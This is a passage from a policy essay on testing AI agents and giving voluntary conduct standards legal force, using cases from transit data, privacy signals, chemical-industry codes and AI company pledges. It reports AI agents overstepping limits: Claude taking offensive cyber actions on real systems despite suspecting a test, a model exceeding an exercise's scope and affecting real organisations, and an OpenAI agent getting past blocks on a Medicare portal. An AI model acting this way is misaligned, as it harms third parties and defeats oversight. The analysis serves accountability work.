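The formula holds only if the trials resemble real use. Running the same invented claimant through the form 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000. If the assistant fails only for people with two part-time jobs and a disputed final payslip, and the test includes no such person, the assistant will pass however many times the tester runs it. A public service gets more of these cases than most organisations do, because people with complicated lives are more likely to need it.

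Updates are another difficulty because a result applies only to the version tested, and developers frequently change their models, their instructions and the tools around them, usually without asking anyone. Repeating the 3,000 trials after every weekly update would mean 156,000 trials a year. Testing only major versions would require fewer trials, but somebody has to define a major version, and the developer knows best which changes matter.

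An agent may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. It could behave better than usual, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In cybersecurity exercises that reached real systems, Claude had reasoned that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real and had the model continue from there. Claude still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. So its belief that it was in a test didn't fully explain its behaviour. This is a worrying result for the model, but it suggests that tests can still be informative when an agent suspects it is being tested.

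Testing an agent can itself do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. If the true rate had been 1%, there would have been a 65% chance of seeing no such actions in 43 runs.

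A tester can avoid that risk by building a copy of the benefits site with no connection to the outside world, though an agent can more easily recognise a copy as a test.

A good result for one model may be weak evidence of how another model from the same company behaves. Suppose a developer sells two assistants, and in identical trials one breaks a rule in 1% of runs and the other in 30%. A certificate for the company would cover both, so any certificate for conduct ought to specify the model and version.

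Published test scenarios also lose their value once developers train on them, so a standard would need a supply of ones that developers haven't seen.

Testing before release can't practically rule out very rare failures. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of runs. If a review of 2 billion runs found 20 breaches, the rate would be one in 100 million, and ruling that out in advance would take 300 million clean trials. For failures like these, a standard has to apply after release, requiring the developer to keep logs, search them, and tell the affected service within a fixed time. A 72-hour deadline starting when the developer records the breach would have required OpenAI to send its email by mid-August, instead of on 10 September.

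The benefits office could help with its own records. If its system receives 50,000 signed claims a month, each one is a trial with a real claimant and whatever version of the agent is running that day. A month without a breach of the refusal clause gives an upper bound of 0.006% on the breach rate. This only works for clauses the office can observe and for agents that identify themselves by signing their claims.

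### Agents that services run themselves

When a service runs its own agent, it has become fairly easy to say who is responsible for what the agent does. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

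Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it a "remarkable submission". The member found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

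The ruling binds no other court, but legislators have taken a similar approach. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a passenger with Moffatt's complaint.

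Liability gives the service a reason to test its agent, but often a weak one, because few customers pursue a claim as Moffatt did. Suppose a chatbot serves a million customers a year and gives 1% of them wrong answers that cost them $500 each. Those customers lose $5 million in total. If one in a hundred of them claims compensation, the company pays $50,000, which may be less than the cost of fixing the chatbot.

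An airline passenger misled by a chatbot can get the fare back, but a benefits claimant misled by one may have no claim to the payment. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered a retired navy welder who had lost six months of disability payments after government staff gave him out-of-date advice about how much he could earn. The court held that wrong advice from a government employee couldn't entitle him to money that the statute didn't allow. Wrong advice from a federal chatbot would probably be treated the same way.

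A conduct standard could do more good here than for the agents people send, because the public office is a customer and can write the standard into its contract. The office could require 3,000 clean trials before launch and after each major update, using invented claimants based on its own difficult cases, and make the supplier pay for correcting wrong answers. As far as the law allows, it could also promise that nobody will lose a payment or miss a deadline because they relied on its chatbot. The supplier can't make claimants that promise, and claimants have no contract through which to ask for it.

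## What separated the standards that worked from those that failed

A benefits office can pay its chatbot supplier to meet a conduct standard. Most transit agencies publish their timetables, though usually nobody pays them to. Websites usually weren't paid to honour the Do Not Track privacy signal either, and most ignored it. The table compares nine standards.

| Standard | Who pays | Who benefits | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who can punish it | Who controls the text | Did law step in? | Result |
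|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFS timetables | Transit agencies | Riders, apps, the agencies | Broken feed yes, old timetable rarely | Apps, and the federal funder since 2023 | Google at first, now contributors' votes | Yes, after 17 years | Spread widely, data often out of date |
| FDX bank data | Banks | Customers and apps | Yes | Nobody for now | Banks and apps in equal numbers | A court halted the US rule | Slow, mostly larger banks |
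| PCI DSS card security | Shops | Cardholders and card issuers | At audits and after a hack | Card networks, through banks | Card networks | No US federal law | Most controls in place, few companies fully compliant |
| Web certificate rules | Certificate authorities | Web users | Yes, in public logs | Browser makers | Authorities and browser makers | No | Persistent offenders lose their place |
| P3P | Websites | Visitors | Only some bad codes | Internet Explorer, by blocking cookies | W3C | Policies legally binding, no cases by 2010 | Thousands of faulty policies |
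| Do Not Track | Websites and ad companies | Visitors | Hardly | Nobody | W3C | Disclosure only, in California | Few sites complied |
| Global Privacy Control | Websites and ad companies | Visitors | Partly | State regulators | Its authors, with states defining the duty | Yes, in several states | Just under half of measurable sites |
| WCAG accessibility | Site owners | Disabled visitors | Mostly | Regulators and courts | W3C | Yes, in the US and Europe | About 96% of popular home pages fail |
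| robots.txt | Crawler operators | Site owners | Yes, in server logs | Site owners, by blocking | IETF since 2022 | Barely | Best-known crawlers mostly obey, anonymous scrapers don't |

(The boiler and electrical codes aren't in the table because those disputes were about who wrote them. Governments had widely adopted both.)

Who controls a standard's text is a poor predictor of whether the standard is adopted. GTFS spread fastest while Google had the final say, and W3C's consensus process produced both P3P and Do Not Track, which failed. Control has more effect on who benefits once a standard is in use.

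### Five explanations

Self-interest explains the two clearest voluntary successes. A timetable feed brings an agency riders, and a search engine needs website owners to keep giving it access. But the certificate rules work even though an authority gains little directly from revoking a customer's certificate on time. Self-interest also motivates compliance with only part of a standard, which is why agencies published their feeds and then let them go out of date.

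GTFS, a format for transit schedules, and P3P, a format for website privacy policies, each had a powerful early user, and companies supplied whatever that user checked. Google Maps helped GTFS because it needed real stops and times to give directions. Internet Explorer looked only for objectionable codes in P3P policies, so websites sent it nonsense.

Among gatekeepers, browser makers get better compliance than card networks mainly because they see more of the conduct they police, although their penalty is also harsher.

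The table offers little evidence that legal requirements make standards work. Most home pages fail WCAG despite the laws that cite it, and GTFS had already spread before the federal rule. Comparisons within a single standard give more reason to think legal requirements help. Many companies honour Global Privacy Control only in states that require it, according to Senator Wyden. British public bodies fixed over half of their accessibility faults after auditors wrote to them.

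Clarity mostly helps the people who check whether a rule is followed, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to follow it. WCAG's contrast requirement is about as clear as a rule can be, yet about 84% of popular home pages break it.

These explanations fit into one rough comparison. A company has reason to comply if:

`b + p × f > c`

A company has a financial reason to comply when the gains from compliance, plus the expected loss from a breach, exceed the cost of complying. The expected loss is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the company would then lose. For a large transit agency, the gains alone exceed the cost. A certificate authority gains little by complying, but it could lose its whole business if caught. If that business earns $50 million a year and prompt revocation costs $1 million in unhappy customers, a 2% chance of expulsion is enough to justify complying. For an American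 shop with an inaccessible website, the expected loss came to about $200 a year.

PCI DSS and bank data sharing don't fit this pattern well. Card networks can impose very large charges for noncompliance, yet few companies meet every PCI DSS requirement, although most controls are in place. Bank data sharing was held up by a dispute over access and price, which a common data format doesn't settle. Entrust is also a poor fit, because it had strong reasons to revoke certificates on time and didn't.

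### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

Nine cases are too few to test much, but researchers have studied one voluntary conduct standard across thousands of factories. The American chemical industry's reputation collapsed after a 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The code required companies to keep reducing waste but let each one decide by how much. Companies assessed themselves, and a board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

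King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports from 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They predicted each factory's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry.
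3. They scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction, and averaged the scores for each company.
4. They compared how much members and non-members improved each year, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox also controlled for every fixed difference between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That estimate was based on little data, because it relied only on companies that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996. The safest conclusion is that membership didn't speed up improvement.

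Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were also more likely to join. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the companies that most need its good name. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also discusses moral hazard, in which companies join and then skip the work. Companies can get away with both more easily when membership makes them look alike to outsiders.

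The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and only non-members' improvement sped up after 1990. King and Lenox suggest the code may have drawn outside attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, by the same researchers (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership reduced accidents. The estimated reduction was 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%, using one method, but only 0.66 using another. Self-interest could explain why pollution rose while accidents fell, since an explosion damages the company's own plant and pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

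### Adding outside auditors

The association made independent audits compulsory from 2005, which should have raised p. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

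*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, gives some likely reasons. Auditors check that a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the standard sets no limit on pollution. The threat of expulsion was also not credible, because the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the code's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so the audits had less to add.

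Outside audits can be useful. The draft reviews research on ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management. The two studies it considers most systematic found that certified facilities cut pollution more than others, but another study found no such link. ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate for managing AI, works in much the same way, so the mixed record is a reason not to expect much from it alone.

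The industry's own defence is weak evidence. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. It does not compare members with non-members, whose emissions might have fallen just as much.

### When the threat of regulation helps

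King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They cite researchers who consider the institute highly successful at reducing accident risk. King and Lenox suspect that voluntary codes need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a company and have no stake in the result.

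Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* similarly finds that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. It also credits research on Responsible Care with helping that programme achieve its promise, which is hard to reconcile with the audit studies.

A threat can also backfire. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies kept their promises to police themselves more often when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with a poor record followed through less. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* sums this up as regulators' "watchful eyes" mattering more than their "shaking fists". The British accessibility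 audits fit that pattern.

Comparing members with non-members may understate the effect of a threat of regulation. EPA (2016), a paper from the US environmental regulator, points out that such a threat targets all polluters, so differences between the two groups fade over time. Its review of American voluntary programmes finds mixed evidence. In one toxic-emissions programme, an early study found that participants cut emissions more than others did, but later studies found little sign of this.

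### What AI companies did with their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight safety commitments to the White House, and nine more signed later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

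The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Protection of model weights averaged 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes work out at 17%.)

The companies did best on promises that served their own interests. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also advertises their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with government, and no company met the one for helping citizens understand the technology. Labelling of AI-generated images and sound scored 92.2%, partly because companies that make neither got full marks. The eight that make images or sound still averaged 83.9%, and many of them follow a shared industry format.

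These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. Nor can the scores show what the companies would have done without the pledges.

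More recent reviews describe companies retreating. In summer 2026, seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic came first and led five of the six areas, but *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that the index found companies reversing bans on military use and changing their red lines. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the index also found the industry failing to deal with "existential" threats.

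Companies can also rewrite their own safety frameworks, the documents that say when they will hold back a dangerous model. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026 under competitive pressure. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. Neither source is especially strong, but both changes are what we would expect from the restraint problem. Still, the frameworks can affect what companies do. Voss also reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run of that kind in August 2026 after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under its framework, and that the pause cut off some business customers mid-task.

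OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It adds independent audits and stronger internal controls, but Duball says it is still self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summarises one of its terms as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House is considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

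*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. The body's testers would probably be well informed, but whether they would be outsiders depends on who appoints and pays them. The Responsible Care audits suggest that what they test also matters, because checking a company's paperwork may change very little.

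### How far the comparison can be trusted

With only nine cases and five explanations, many different accounts could seem convincing, and some of the explanations come from the same cases that the table uses to test them. The results are also measured differently. WCAG's failure rate counts every page with at least one fault, and PCI DSS would also look like a failure on that kind of measure.

The cases in the table are also there because people know about them. Suppose engineers publish 1,000 specifications, and 100 of them have a powerful company's support. Ten of those 100 catch on, and so do nine of the other 900. Anyone who studies only the 19 successes will see that more than half had such support and may conclude that it is usually enough, although 90 of the 100 specifications that had it failed. The table includes failures, but P3P and Do Not Track are famous partly because large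 companies argued over them. The table leaves out specifications that nobody ever used.

Comparisons within one standard are less exposed to this problem, so the British audits and the differences between states in Global Privacy Control deserve more weight than comparisons between standards like GTFS and WCAG, which differ in almost every way.

AI agents differ from all nine cases because many of them pass for people and because they can break rules that their developers want them to keep. The companies in the table mostly chose whether to comply, but nothing suggests that OpenAI decided its agent should get past the blocks on the Medicare portal. A high chance of being caught and a large penalty would give a developer good reason to test and monitor its agents, but the agents could still break the rules.

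## Ways to give a voluntary standard legal force

A government can attach a penalty to a voluntary standard without writing any technical text. It can copy the standard into law, accept it as evidence of compliance with a broader law, require suppliers to meet it, offer a defence in court to companies that follow it, or punish companies that promise to follow it and don't. A law that copies a standard applies even to companies that don't want to follow it. Purchasing conditions, court defences and rules against broken promises mostly affect companies that want something in return, such as a contract or a good reputation.

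### Copying the standard into law

A law can make an existing standard binding by citing it. This method is called incorporation by reference, and US transit and accessibility rules both use it. The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires US federal agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to their own. The Act's definition of a standard includes management practices, so a standard like ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI, could qualify.

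OMB explains the duty in Circular A-119, which gives agencies considerable discretion. Under the exception for "impractical" standards, they can reject one that would be ineffective or more burdensome than another. OMB also asks agencies to prefer performance standards, which require a result but not a particular method, and to consider whether small companies could comply with a standard and whether the agency could enforce it.

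A federal benefits agency could require that AI agents be identifiable when they use a claimant's account. It could accept Web Bot Auth, the IETF's draft method for signing requests, as one way to comply once the draft is finished. Visa's protocol for shopping agents isn't a consensus standard, so the agency could use it only if no consensus standard would meet the need.

The main drawback of citing a standard in law is that the law falls behind the standard. A federal rule can cite only a particular edition, because otherwise a private committee could change the law without a public process. The 2018 edition of the International Building Code, which many cities and states have adopted, cites ten standards for steel and aluminium from ASTM, a standards body. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), ASTM has since updated nine of the ten.

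People may also have to pay to read the law when it incorporates a standard. ASTM sells its standards, and in April 2024 UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, posted ten of them for free without a licence. ASTM sued, as LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026) recounts. On 7 April 2026 a federal appeals court refused to order the standards taken down while the case continues, because it found that UpCodes would probably win on fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain kinds of copying. UpCodes is a business, but another appeals court had already protected a non-profit that did the same thing, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*.

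The law firm Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* describes the evidence on lost sales as about even, since people in the industry want the latest edition rather than the one in the law. Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that a lofty purpose doesn't turn copying into fair use. A standards body that relies on sales would also need other income if its best-known texts became free. Standards for AI agents mostly avoid this dispute because the IETF and W3C publish theirs for free, but ISO/IEC 42001 would raise it, since ISO charges for copies.

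### Presumption of conformity in the European Union

The EU usually writes the duty into law and leaves the details to a harmonised standard, which goes through these steps:

1. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write it.
2. A committee of experts drafts the text. Commission officials attend and advise, but they don't draft or vote.
3. The standards body invites comments in a public enquiry and then normally holds a formal vote.
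4. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Regulators can give a voluntary standard legal force by presuming that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can choose another method, but then it has to show that the method meets the law.

The AI Act, which passed in 2024, uses this system for "high-risk" AI. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the EU then amended the Act in 2026, partly because the standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, sets out the current dates:

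| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans added by the 2026 amendment |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as judging who qualifies for public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The 2027 date is 16 months later than the original. So far, companies can use one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

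The schedule for the next standards will be tight. The draft on keeping logs, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is listed for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission again takes about three months to cite it, companies will have the final legal text around the start of September, three months before the rules apply. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, should come out in January.

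To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. This is quicker, but it favours those who could afford to take part from the beginning. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that corporate interests held 56% of the places in France's national expert group on AI standards, 50% in the UK's and 58% in the Netherlands', according to Euronews (2025).

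The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, because it wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission had replied to an earlier request that it held no documents listing them. On 25 November 2026 the ombudsman found no maladministration but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). EN 18286 is also for sale rather than free, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue page *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

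For agents, the standards' content is a bigger limitation than their lateness. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the drafting committee, told the campaign group that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. EN 18286 covers how a company manages quality, so, as with ISO/IEC 42001, a benefits office can't use it to find out whether an agent stops when a page denies it access. The logging standard looks more useful, because testers need the developer's logs to check most rules about conduct.

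The high-risk rules would cover a system that the office uses to judge claims, but probably not the assistant that a claimant uses to fill in the form. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards under the Act's separate rules for the general-purpose models that such assistants run on. It points companies instead to its code of practice, which doesn't bring a presumption of conformity.

Where harmonised standards fall short, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has suggested that it do this to cover safety and fundamental rights. That approach would give elected governments more control, but the Commission would need to find engineers to write the specifications.

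### Making it a condition of a contract

A government can require its suppliers to follow a standard without passing a law. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that US agencies ask contractors to show that they follow NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It also reports that buyers increasingly ask bidders to support the Model Context Protocol, the common way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

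Defence contracts show what it takes to enforce a standard once it is written into a contract. Contractors that hold sensitive information have to meet NIST's 110 security requirements, but for years they mostly attested to their own compliance. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not fully met security requirements in its defence and space contracts. In November 2025 the Defense Department began phasing in formal assessments. Because these cost money, some small suppliers may decide not to bid.

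A contract works well for a chatbot that a benefits office buys, but the office has no contract with the developer of a claimant's assistant. The office might still have some influence if that developer also sells to the government. The government could ask the developer to make all its agents, including those it offers to the public, sign their requests to public websites. This would not affect developers that have no government customers.

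### Protecting companies that comply

A safe harbour gives a company that follows a named standard some protection from liability. Ohio passed one for data breaches in 2018. If hackers steal customers' data and the customers sue, a business can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

A safe harbour is worth only as much as the threat of being sued. If a company has a 2% chance each year of losing a $5 million case, its expected loss is $100,000, so a security programme that costs $60,000 a year and guarantees a successful defence pays for itself. If the chance is 0.5%, the defence saves only $25,000, less than the programme costs. Developers of agents may be closer to the lower risk, since the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant made one of the most obvious claims against them harder to win.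 If so, a safe harbour offered now would give them protection they hardly need.

A safe harbour could also weaken the ordinary law of negligence. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, though most tugs didn't have them either. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution. A safe harbour moves that judgement from the court to whoever wrote the standard. If the standard were ISO/IEC 42001, a company could qualify with good paperwork even if its agent behaved badly.

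Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, had a better design. A company could use the defence only if it had found and fixed the violation itself and followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. This rewards companies for searching their logs, which is how OpenAI found the breach of the Australian Medicare portal.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

Regulators can use consumer law to punish a company for breaking a voluntary standard if the company told the public that it followed the standard. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle allegations by the FTC, the US consumer regulator, that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking cookies. One allegation was that Google had wrongly claimed to follow an advertising industry code of conduct. The accessibility company accessiBe also settled with the FTC over a false claim about the Web Content Accessibility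 Guidelines (WCAG).

The penalty was large because Google was already under an FTC order from an earlier case. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, although it can negotiate a payment. It can also get an order against the company, and breaking that order carries fines.

Under EU consumer law, a company misleads consumers if it says it is bound by a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. "Our agent stops when a site refuses it" would probably qualify as such a commitment, and "we aim to respect websites' wishes" would not. So a standard for agents would be easier to enforce if it required signatories to publish specific commitments.

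But a company can avoid the risk by promising less. OpenAI's crawler documentation now warns that robots.txt may not apply to pages its assistant loads for a user, so OpenAI breaks no promise if the assistant ignores the file on those visits. California closed this gap for safety frameworks, which large developers of the most advanced models have had to publish and follow since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law deals with catastrophic risks, so it doesn't help a claimant whose assistant invented an income figure.

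### The case against legislating early, and the case for it

Critics of early mandates worry that the law will freeze technology that is still changing. Web Bot Auth is a draft, and engineers haven't agreed on how one agent should pass a person's permission to another. A rule that cited today's text could make developers build something that the IETF later abandons. The AI Act also shows the risk of legislating early, since it set deadlines before anyone had written the standards. Raposo (2026) goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only postponed the problem.

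A rule that sets a result instead of a format is less likely to freeze anything. But whether an early rule is worthwhile also depends on how well somebody enforces it. Suppose badly behaved agents cost the public $2 million a month and a better standard will be ready in two years, so waiting costs $48 million. An early rule has a 60% chance of needing replacement, and then 500 developers would each spend $50,000 on switching, an expected cost of $15 million. If the rule prevents half the harm, it saves $24 million and is worth having. If it prevents a quarter, it saves $12 million and isn't. (This leaves out the everyday cost of compliance, which would raise the bar.)

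Weak enforcement is therefore the most serious objection to an early mandate. Most popular home pages fail WCAG despite the laws that cite it. A mandate raises the penalty for a breach, but it doesn't make breaches easier to detect, and a benefits office can't report an agent that it mistakes for a claimant. This is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves before requiring anything more ambitious.

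Mandates can also favour the largest companies. A $75,000 conformance test costs 1.5 cents per user for a developer with 5 million users, but $75 per user for a charity with 1,000. Legislators can reduce this disadvantage by scaling the duty to the number of users, or by exempting small organisations, as the European Accessibility Act does for service providers with few staff and low turnover. Large companies can also influence a mandate through the committee that writes the standard, which an exemption does not prevent.

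The case for giving a standard legal force early starts with rules that are profitable to break. While a rule such as a booking limit stays voluntary, careful developers lose customers to careless ones. Opponents can answer that a gatekeeper will enforce the rules, as browser makers did with certificate authorities. That may happen in shopping, where Visa can withdraw an agent's payment tokens. Nobody has similar power over agents that fill in public forms, except perhaps the public office itself, which also has to serve everyone entitled to claim.

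Contracts also leave out people who never agreed to them. Someone who finds no appointments left because other people's AI agents took them has no contract to sue on. Courts can sometimes apply negligence or trespass law instead, but this is slow. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and nine months later the appeals court expressly declined to set a general rule for agents.

The objection that legal mandates freeze technology barely applies to a duty to report incidents, because a deadline for telling a public body about a breach doesn't depend on any technical format. Such a law could have shortened OpenAI's 83-day delay in telling Services Australia without specifying how agents should work.

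### Where the law stands in late 2026

US federal policy is still mostly voluntary. NIST's agent initiative produces guidelines, and the White House accord relies on the six companies that signed it in September to police themselves. National Law Review predicts that NIST's voluntary guidelines will end up in contracts, sector rules and negligence suits, as its risk framework did within about 18 months. The prediction is reasonable for contracts. The article also says that the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force is looking for standards that define reasonable care. That claim is less reliable, because the executive order that created the task force made challenging state AI laws its only job.

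Congress hasn't passed a general law on how agents must behave. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for careless design and for breaking express warranties. In one market, ticket sales, the BOTS Act of 2016 already makes it illegal to get around the technical controls that sellers use to enforce purchase limits. In the first cases under the act, in 2021, the FTC obtained judgments of over $31 million against three ticket brokers, who paid about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. A similar law for public appointments would need few changes.

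State laws cover AI agents only partially. A company in California can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. Since January 2026, Texas has required government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and it bans AI built to encourage crime or self-harm. The Texas bans depend on intent, so they wouldn't cover an agent that got past a block without being told to. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require the largest developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The act concerns severe harms, so the Medicare breach, which caused no known injury, probably wouldn't have counted.

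EU authorities began enforcing the AI Act's transparency rules on 2 August (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Banks and other businesses have to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. The amendment that delayed the rules for high-risk systems didn't postpone this duty (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026). Because the duty protects people, an assistant that writes to a caseworker may have to disclose that it is an AI, but one that only fills in a web form doesn't have to tell the website.

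Australia has announced the most direct response to a misbehaving agent. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. This offence would suit agents well because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Neither proposal is law yet, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government would find people capable of doing the testing.

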